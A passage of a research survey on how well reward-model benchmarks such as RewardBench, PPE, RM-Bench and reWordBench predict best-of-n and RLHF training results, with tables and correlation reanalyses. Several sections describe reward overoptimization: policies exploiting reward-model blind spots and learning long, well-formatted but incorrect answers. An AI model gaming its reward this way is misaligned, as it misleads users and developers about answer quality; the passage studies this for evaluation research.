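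The evidence for RMB is thinner than the evidence for RewardBench 2. Zhou and colleagues show the Spearman coefficients only as bars in charts, and the scale of their summary chart runs from −0.3 to 0.6. They tested only scalar reward models, and their leaderboard has eight of these. With eight models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore support RMB over RewardBench, but they don't show that RMB is a precise guide.

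The best reward model for one generator may not be the best for another. Frick and colleagues reported how often reward models picked a correct answer from 32, averaged over PPE's five correctness tests, for each of four generators. With answers from Llama 3 8B, the reward model InternLM2-7B picked a correct answer 58.1% of the time and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B only 50.2%. With answers from Claude 3 Haiku, OffsetBias reached 59.2% and InternLM2-7B only 46.2%.

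Other reward models also changed rank between generators. PPE has results for 13 reward models, excluding a deliberately naive baseline. Their rankings on responses from Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku have a Spearman correlation of only 0.43. For the other pairs of generators, the correlation is between 0.63 and 0.85. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each result is based on at most 640 prompts and the prompts differed between generators. Still, if the true order changes with the generator, no single ranking can be right for all generators.

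The same data support the worry about strong generators. The best and worst of the 13 reward models were 12 points apart with GPT-4o mini, which Frick and colleagues expected to be the hardest to judge, and 18 to 23 points apart with the other three generators. The team had already removed, for each generator, the prompts that were too easy or too hard for it.

Validations from 2026 have mostly applied the method to new kinds of task, often with weaker results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results, which was low but better than the 0.09 of two other personalised benchmarks. The paper also reports NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and the new benchmark scored 0.92. The other two scored 0.66 and 0.70 despite having almost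 no rank correlation, so high NDCG values are less impressive than they look.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested several reward models on questions about images, measuring how well each picked from 16 answers and how well it matched the labels of recent benchmarks. The model that was best at picking answers was the worst at matching the labels.

A validation is also only as good as its measure of answer quality. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, sampled 16 replies from each of four policies and rated the chosen ones with BERTScore, which measures how closely a text resembles a reference text. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A high correlation would show that the benchmark predicts resemblance to the reference, which may not help a client.

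### What happens as n grows?

Most of these studies use a fixed number of answers. A reward model that does well with five answers may do badly with 32, because a larger batch contains more answers that the model overrates, as well as more good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as the main danger of a large n.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, 45% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 5% are wrong in a way that fools the reward model into giving them its highest scores. Otherwise the reward model is perfect. It picks a correct answer from a batch of k if the batch contains no fooling answer and at least one correct one, and the probability of that is

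$$p(k)=0.95^k-0.45^k$$

The first term is the chance that none of the k answers fools the reward model, and the second subtracts the chance that all of them are wrong in ordinary ways. With one answer, p is 50%. It rises to 77% with four, then falls to 66% with eight and 19% with 32, far below the 50% for a random pick.

On pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, this reward model has an accuracy of 90%, because it scores only one wrong answer in ten above the correct ones. Another reward model might have noisier scores but no such blind spot, with its scores for correct and wrong answers forming two overlapping bell curves. It would get only 80% of pairs right, but from 32 of the same generator's answers, it would pick a correct one more than 90% of the time. Accuracy would rank the first model higher even though the second is better for best-of-n, because accuracy counts every mistake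 equally, while best-of-n is sensitive to the few mistakes among the top-scoring answers.

PPE can reveal this kind of failure because it records how often the pick is correct for every batch size K up to 32. Frick and colleagues plot the results as a best-of-K curve beside that of a perfect reward model, and the gap between the curves shows how often the reward model misses an available correct answer. At K = 32, a perfect reward model would be right every time, since the team kept only prompts with at least one correct answer among the 32. The best reward model in the study, Athene-RM-70B, was right 61% to 68% of the time, depending on the generator.

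For all 13 reward models and all four generators, the average rate at K = 32 was below the average peak. Small falls may be due to chance, because noise tends to inflate the highest point of a curve. But some were large enough to suggest overoptimization. InternLM2-7B's rate fell from a peak of 56.5% to 46.2% with Claude 3 Haiku's answers, but by less than three points with Llama 3 8B's. A developer could therefore use the curve for a generator similar to their own to decide how many answers to draw, which they couldn't do with a single accuracy figure.

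Another option is to change how the pick is made. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) discusses an existing method that stops quality from falling as n grows, but finds that it is too cautious in practice and gives worse results than necessary at moderate n.

In PPE's data, blind spots like the one in the example were too rare to make accuracy useless. Viola ranked PPE's reward models by how far their picks from 32 answers fell short of the best available answer, then checked how well several statistics reproduced that ranking. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt did this well, with a median Kendall correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.86 over the five tests. The ordinary correlation between scores and correctness, pooled over all prompts, reached only 0.64, partly because a reward model can raise its pooled correlation by recognising easy prompts, which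 doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. However, Viola measured accuracy on the same answers that the reward models were picking from, an advantage that a public benchmark doesn't have.

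## Does a higher score mean better training?

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so a reward model's mistake affects only the answer being chosen. In training, the language model learns from the scores, so any kind of mistake that earns a high score becomes more common. Two teams tested whether benchmark scores still predict how well the language model performs after training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of one language model with DPO and had people vote on the results. Malik and colleagues used seventeen reward models with PPO and measured the results with automatic tests.

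### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness, for a total of 128,000.

Each reward model then scored all of these answers, and its highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response. For the rejected response, the team drew one rank at random, such as seventh, and took the answer that each reward model had placed at that rank. DPO on the resulting 8,000 pairs produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had ranked the answers.

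For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting. The team collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models, and converted them into Arena scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Reward model used in training | Gain over the untrained model | Arena score | 95% interval |
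|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | +11 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 0 | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
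| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best policy scored 38 points higher than its starting point, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of direct comparisons against it. It came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that scored 1228.

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from. The differences are well within the margin of error, so training with these four reward models probably did no harm, but it produced no visible improvement. The top four policies clearly improved on the starting model, and ArmoRM's probably did. The order within each group is uncertain. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with the 340B reward model scored lowest, and the one trained with InternLM2's 7B model scored 31 points higher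 than the one trained with its 20B model.

Voters sometimes prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points. Frick and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores to account for length and formatting. The top five policies kept their order, and the gap between first and last shrank only from 44 points to 39, so style explains little of the result.

The team had picked the nine reward models partly because they did well on RewardBench. Within this group, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores, so the higher-ranked reward models tended to produce the less popular policies. The sample contained no bad reward models, so this result doesn't show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign. But RewardBench didn't help with choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard.

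PPE did better, and Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and the Arena scores. Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, ahead of the measures based on correct and incorrect answers. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training, so high scores elsewhere don't make up for it.

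By contrast, a reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the PPE project from the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, lists the scores on hard prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reproduced the voters' ranking of 20 chatbots almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with only 56.6% of votes on individual pairs of answers, the lowest figure of the nine. Mistakes on individual pairs largely cancel out when hundreds of pairs are averaged for each chatbot, but DPO learns from the individual pairs.

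### How much can nine results show?

With only nine results, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be almost perfect or too weak to be useful.

The number of measures tried is another reason for caution. Frick and colleagues compared the Arena scores with seven metrics in each of seven categories of human votes and five metrics on each of five correctness tests, for a total of 74 correlations. If 74 measures were worthless and unrelated to each other, the best of them would typically reach a correlation of about 0.75 with nine outcomes by luck (own calculation). PPE's measures overlap a great deal, so the best correlation expected by luck is lower. With 20 unrelated measures, for example, it would typically be about 0.63. Most people would have tried accuracy first, so the 0.77 is more believable than the 0.80, which came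 from trying several ways of combining categories.

Four of PPE's authors, including Frick, had also worked on Athene-70B, the project that produced Athene-RM. The voting was blind, so their involvement could not have influenced the votes. But the two Athene reward models account for much of the correlation between PPE and the outcome. The table below shows how two of PPE's measures correlate with the Arena scores with and without those two models.

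| PPE measure | All nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes, hard prompts | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Average accuracy on the correctness tests | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Both correlations were calculated for this report from the published scores. Removing the best performers from a sample tends to lower a correlation, and 0.28 is based on seven results instead of nine, so it is no more reliable than 0.71. Still, PPE would have given little help to a developer choosing among those seven. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of them on hard prompts, but the policy trained with it did no better than the untrained model. OffsetBias was second from the bottom, yet its policy gained 22 points.

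PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench because its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. This makes the test more realistic for a developer who wants to please Chatbot Arena users, but the result is weaker evidence for someone training a model to summarise medical records.

Finally, the training method gave the policy little chance to exploit the reward models' errors. Frick and colleagues point out that they tested only DPO and only one starting model. The reward models labelled a fixed set of answers once, before training began, so the policy could not search for new answers that they overrated. DPO also used only the order of the answers, whereas PPO also uses the size of the scores and has the reward model score new answers throughout training.

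### Seventeen reward models and PPO

Malik and colleagues started PPO training from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model that wrote the answers in their best-of-n study. They trained the 17 reward models themselves, varying the base model, the preference data and settings such as the learning rate. The preference data came from the Tulu mix, about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. All the reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to set up otherwise. This ruled out reward models built on Qwen, for example.

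The prompts for PPO came from the Tulu mix. The team scored each trained policy by its average on nine tests from Ai2's Tulu 3 evaluation suite. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the Tulu data averaged 60.3.

| No. | Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
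| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
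| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

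Suppose a developer picks reward model 13, which has the highest RewardBench 2 score. PPO training with it raises the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. Reward model 8, which ranks thirteenth on the benchmark, would have raised it to 60.7, so the developer gains only 0.4 of the 6.6 points available. For best-of-n sampling, model 13 would have been the right choice.

Yet over all 17 reward models, the benchmark scores and the PPO results have a Pearson correlation of about +0.72 (own calculation, as are the other correlations for this experiment). To see how both can be true, it helps to work through the formula:

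$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and $y_i$ is the result after PPO. The averages, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, are 56.6 and 57.1. Number 12, which was deliberately trained to prefer worse answers, is 50.5 points below average on the benchmark and 19.1 below average after PPO. It therefore contributes about 966 of the numerator's total of about 1,118, or 86%. Dividing 1,118 by the denominator, about 1,562, gives a correlation of 0.72. Without number 12, the correlation is 0.21.

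Leaving out all three reward models with flipped labels changes the correlation to −0.72, so higher benchmark scores now go with worse policies. This is mainly due to a difference between two groups among the remaining 14. The last five in the table average 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 after PPO, while the other nine average 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 after PPO.

Among the nine, the correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval of about −0.79 to 0.49, so there may be no relationship. Their benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but their PPO results span only 1.2. Much of that 1.2 could be chance, since the PPO results of numbers 4 and 7 differ by 0.8 even though Malik and colleagues list the same base model, data, learning rate and training length for both.

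The team's reporting method may also have made the reward models look more alike. For each one, they tried various training settings and reported the best checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from partway through training. Careful developers do this too, but it hides any later decline. A reward model that allowed steady improvement could have the same result in the table as one that led to overoptimization soon after a good start.

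Malik and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives a rough signal at the low end, where it identifies reward models that will ruin a policy. Above a score of about 50, PPO results level off, provided the reward model suits the policy. They note that Ivison and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that reward models with different accuracies performed about equally well in PPO.

### Other benchmarks have the same problem

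Malik and colleagues also scored the 17 reward models on four benchmarks besides RewardBench 2, and those scores correlated with the PPO results in much the same way.

| Predictor of the PPO result | All 17 | Without the three with flipped labels | Nine matched to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
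| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| Best-of-n result | 0.85 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

With nine results, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the last column comes close. PPE's human votes look best in every column, which fits Frick and colleagues' finding. But relying on them would not have prevented a poor choice, because number 15, which trained a policy that scored 56.4, ties for first place on that measure with number 4, whose policy scored 59.5. The other four benchmarks all rank a reward model based on Llama Instruct first.

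As the last row shows, actual best-of-n performance on this policy's own answers predicted the PPO results no better than most of the benchmarks did, so benchmark design is only part of the problem. Testing a reward model with best-of-n takes less compute than running PPO, but a developer can't assume that the result will carry over.

### Lineage, and why to copy the recipe

Malik and colleagues attribute the five poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. In three cases the mismatch is in lineage, the chain of models from which each descends. Both descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta turned it into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while Ai2 separately turned it into Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained that further into Tulu 3 8B RL. A reward model built on Tulu 3 8B RL counts as matched because it belongs to the Tulu branch, but one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does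 not, even though it shares a base model with the policy.

The cleanest comparison is between reward model number 2 and numbers 13 and 14. Malik and colleagues list the same data, learning rate and number of passes through the data for all three. Number 2, built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, produced a policy that scored 60.4. Numbers 13 and 14, built on Llama Instruct, produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing only the base model lowered the score by about five points, much more than scores varied between repeated runs. They also reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker drift penalty, and the gap remained.

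The other mismatch is in the training prompts. Reward models 16 and 17 match the policy's lineage, but they were trained only on the Skywork data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. With the same settings as number 17, reward models trained on the Tulu mix, alone or combined with Skywork, produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.4. This effect is smaller and rests on two reward models. The prompts may also not be the cause. The Tulu mix includes answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so the reward models trained on it had already learned from the policy's own writing.

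*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives some evidence that it matters which model writes the answers used to train a reward model. It trained one reward model on pairs of answers from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts and GPT-4.1 as the labeller for both. After GRPO with the first reward model, the policy had a win rate of 26.8%, as judged by GPT-4.1, and scored 0.304 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. With the second, its win rate was 22.4% and its HealthBench score was 0.280. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The paper suggests that the stronger model's answers taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an AI judge.

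Based on their PPO results, Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to "take the recipe" of the top reward model on a leaderboard rather than download the model itself. The recipe is the model's data and training method, which developers should apply to a model from their own policy's lineage. This takes more work, since the developer has to train a reward model and may have to collect preference pairs for the prompts that PPO will use.

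The advice protects against the five-point loss, but the experiment doesn't show that a benchmark can identify the best recipe. On every base model where the team tried each dataset alone and both together, the combination had the highest average benchmark score. Using that combination on Tulu 3 8B SFT produced number 2, which had a benchmark score of 68.0 and a PPO result of 60.4. Number 8, trained with a higher learning rate on only the Tulu data, had a benchmark score of 55.5 and a PPO result of 60.7. Once the reward models matched the policy, using the recipe with the much higher benchmark score made no measurable difference to the PPO result.

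The lineage finding may also not generalize, since it comes from one policy and one alternative lineage. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B came from the same family as the policy, but training with it brought no improvement. InternLM2-7B-Reward came from a different family and produced the third-best policy. DPO may be less sensitive to lineage because it uses the reward model only to order a fixed set of answers, or the quality of these reward models may have mattered more. Neither experiment can separate the two explanations.

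There is better evidence that the right reward model depends in some way on the policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports PPO runs with several policies and reward models, scored on 20 benchmarks. One policy scored 78.6 on coding after training with InternLM2's 7B reward model, compared with 74.7 with Skywork's 8B model. Another policy did better with Skywork's model, scoring 67.5 on coding compared with 59.2 with InternLM2's.

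### Newer policies and GRPO

Several experiments from 2026 have repeated the test with newer models. In the broadest, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies from the Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They used 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores and ran each combination of policy and reward model three times, for a total of 156 training runs. They trained with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and GRPO gave similar results.

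The team used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement of true quality. They also used ArmoRM to label the pairs on which they measured accuracy, and took those pairs from the training prompts. Sharing the same prompts and judge should have made it unusually easy to predict improvement from accuracy, but the Spearman correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

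Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did worse still, and its correlation with improvement was negative. Shang and colleagues also calculated how much a developer would lose by trusting each measure, which they call regret:

$$\text{regret}=100\times\frac{R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

$R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest improvement from any of the reward models, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the improvement from the one with the highest accuracy. A regret of 0 means that the chosen model was the best one, and 100 means that it produced no improvement. Choosing by RewardBench 2 score led to high regret. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the top-scoring reward model produced an improvement of 0.4 points and the best one produced 6.6, so regret would be 94.

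The general pattern held when Shang and colleagues changed the prompts, replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, or used a GPT model to compare the trained policies with the originals. They also tried versions of accuracy that exclude mistakes unlikely to affect training. These usually predicted improvement better, but their correlations with it were also below 0.4.

These results are consistent with the lineage finding but don't test it, because each reward model was used to train policies from three families and couldn't match them all. It is still unknown whether RewardBench 2 would have correctly ranked reward models that matched their policies.

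Results from two narrower studies are mixed. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench*, the benchmark for individual users' preferences, correlated significantly better than scores on other benchmarks with the quality of the resulting answers, in both PPO and best-of-n sampling. *R-Align* (2026), which studied generative judges, found a Pearson correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and the quality of the trained policies.

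In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate judges mostly trained weaker creative-writing policies. The researchers also compared versions of a single 4B judge that reasons before giving its verdict, saved at several points as training raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final, most accurate one.

Large differences in accuracy still mattered in their experiments. Training a 4B judge that gives its verdict directly, instead of using it off the shelf, raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961. This fits Malik and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy can rule out poor reward models but doesn't help much in choosing among good ones.

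However, there are three reasons to doubt the reversals in Raychev and colleagues' results. The evaluator that produced the ratings gives its verdicts without reasoning, as do the judges whose policies it mostly favoured. A different judge compared the best policies from both kinds of training and chose those trained by the less accurate judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line, which human readers would probably have penalised more than the evaluator did.

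*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Judges scored answers to science questions against a list of criteria, and GRPO used the scores to train a policy. A judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of test answers, but during training it gave almost the same score to all four answers in each group the researchers examined. GRPO therefore had little information about which answer to favour. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters spread its scores more widely, and the policy trained with it received the best ratings from GPT-4o. The researchers examined only eight groups per judge and tested the policies on 100 prompts, but the result agrees with Razin and colleagues' theory that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is.

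## Which pairs can be solved from surface features?

Accuracy predicts training results poorly partly because a reward model can get a pair right from surface features alone. If the chosen response is usually longer or tidier, a reward model that scores long, tidy answers higher will do well on the benchmark. A policy trained with that reward model will then learn to write long, tidy answers, whether or not they are correct.

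These surface features include length, formatting such as headings and bullet points, wording habits that reveal which model or person wrote an answer, and fluency. *Reward Under Attack* studied reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step and found that they reward answers that merely sound like careful reasoning.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives one example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

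### Cues in RewardBench's own pairs

RewardBench's easiest pairs set responses from GPT-4 Turbo against responses from Alpaca 7B. The GPT-4 Turbo responses are better, but a reward model can also pick them by recognising the stronger model's style. Liu and colleagues make this objection to any benchmark that pairs a strong model with a weak one. A high score on such pairs doesn't show whether the reward model responded to content or style.

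*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the mathematics pairs, every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A one-line program that looks for the box would get all 447 pairs right without doing any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Format therefore accounted for only part of the original score, since 73% is still well above chance even with the box on the rejected solution.

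Length is a cue in these pairs too, but the shorter answer tends to be the right one. People who write reference solutions skip steps they can do in their heads. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that the human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for solutions a language model wrote step by step.

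Kim and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by keeping the problems and changing who wrote the solutions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and collected wrong solutions from other language models. They also had 14 reward models pick the best of 64 solutions by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small model trained for mathematics. The table gives accuracy on four kinds of pair, and its last column gives the share of these best-of-64 picks that were correct.

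| Reward model | Human solution against GPT-4 error (as in RewardBench) | GPT-4o rewrite against GPT-4 error | Human solution against Gemma 2 27B error | GPT-4o rewrite against a random model's error | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 87.8 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 37.8 |
| oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 20.2 | 77.9 | 50.6 | 26.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 79.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
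| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 26.6 | 42.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 70.7 | 88.9 | 52.8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8 | 38.8 | 17.6 | 60.9 | 37.0 |

The small oasst model got 95.1% of RewardBench's math pairs right, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions, with the wrong solutions unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop to length bias. GRM-Gemma-2B's score rose from 66.9% to 98.4% after the same rewrite. The models were the same in both tests, so these shifts can't reflect a change in their mathematical ability.

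ArmoRM scored highest on RewardBench's pairs and ReasonEval lowest, but they were almost equally good at picking solutions. ReasonEval and the Qwen model are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, so missing steps may put them at a disadvantage. Across the 14 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench's pairs has a Pearson correlation of only 0.18 with best-of-64 results. The correlation is 0.91 for the pairs that compare a GPT-4o rewrite with a random model's error (own calculations).

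### RM-Bench: one answer in three styles

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to separate style from correctness. Its 1,327 prompts cover mathematics (529), safety (441), coding (228) and general chat (129). The paper also gives 183 as the number of chat prompts, and its published chat percentages fit only that number, so the original results probably come from a slightly larger set.

For mathematics and coding, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and automatic checks identified one correct and one incorrect answer, so the errors occurred naturally. For chat, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to corrupt a text and had it insert a factual error into its own correct answer. People then checked both versions.

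Of the 441 safety prompts, 157 only sound dangerous. For these, GPT-4o wrote both the chosen response, which helps, and the rejected one, which refuses. The other 284 prompts are harmful, and the chosen response refuses. GPT-4o wrote these refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could use authorship as a cue.

Each response exists in three styles. The first is GPT-4o's usual output, which is detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o removed the formatting to produce a detailed plain version, then summarised that version to produce a concise one. For chat, the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens respectively.

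Three chosen and three rejected versions allow nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and a less elaborate style in the hard ones. The overall score is the average of the accuracies on these three sets.

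A rule that always picks the more elaborate style, and guesses when the styles match, is a more revealing baseline than random guessing. It would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, which averages 50%, the same as random guessing. The table compares this hypothetical rule with four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested in October 2024.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
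|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |
| Always the more elaborate style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the 36 models in the results, yet it did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. Its accuracy on these hard pairs was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding. The Tulu model's scores are close to those of the imaginary rule. These results describe the reward models of 2024, not today's.

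A preference for plain answers is a style bias, but it raises hard accuracy, which Liu and colleagues treat as the measure of resistance to style. SOLAR, a chat model that they scored as a reward model, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests that it has this bias. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore more informative than hard accuracy alone. A reward model that ignored style would have a gap near zero.

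Liu and colleagues tested whether biased reward models produce biased policies. They took four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies trained with them using PPO. They measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, changed after a correction for length and Markdown. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat tended to produce policies that relied less on style. But there were only four reward models, and the trend depends heavily on one of them, which had a hard accuracy of 52.8% while the others had between 12.6% and 20.2%.

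The evidence that RM-Bench predicts a policy's general ability is also thin. Liu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results on mathematics, coding and safety tests, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the relationship strong in the abstract, but its p-value is 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Together, the correlation and p-value imply about 12 data points, which would be the same four reward models counted once for each of the three subjects. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding, because they say code varies less in style. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, RM-Bench was no better than RewardBench at ranking the reward models that matched the policy.

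### Rewriting the pairs without changing the answer

RM-Bench tests for two cues that its developers chose in advance. *reWordBench* tests more broadly whether RewardBench scores stay the same when the items change in ways that shouldn't matter. Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench's items, usually making the same kind of change to both responses, so the better response should have stayed better.

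Some changes are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, or text converted to speech and transcribed back. A third kind targets particular subjects, such as Python code, where one transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models on altered versions of RewardBench items, and all of them lost accuracy. Artificial changes often pushed accuracy below chance, and natural-looking ones also caused large drops. Of the seven scalar reward models, the best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. The leaderboard order therefore depended partly on the exact wording of the items.

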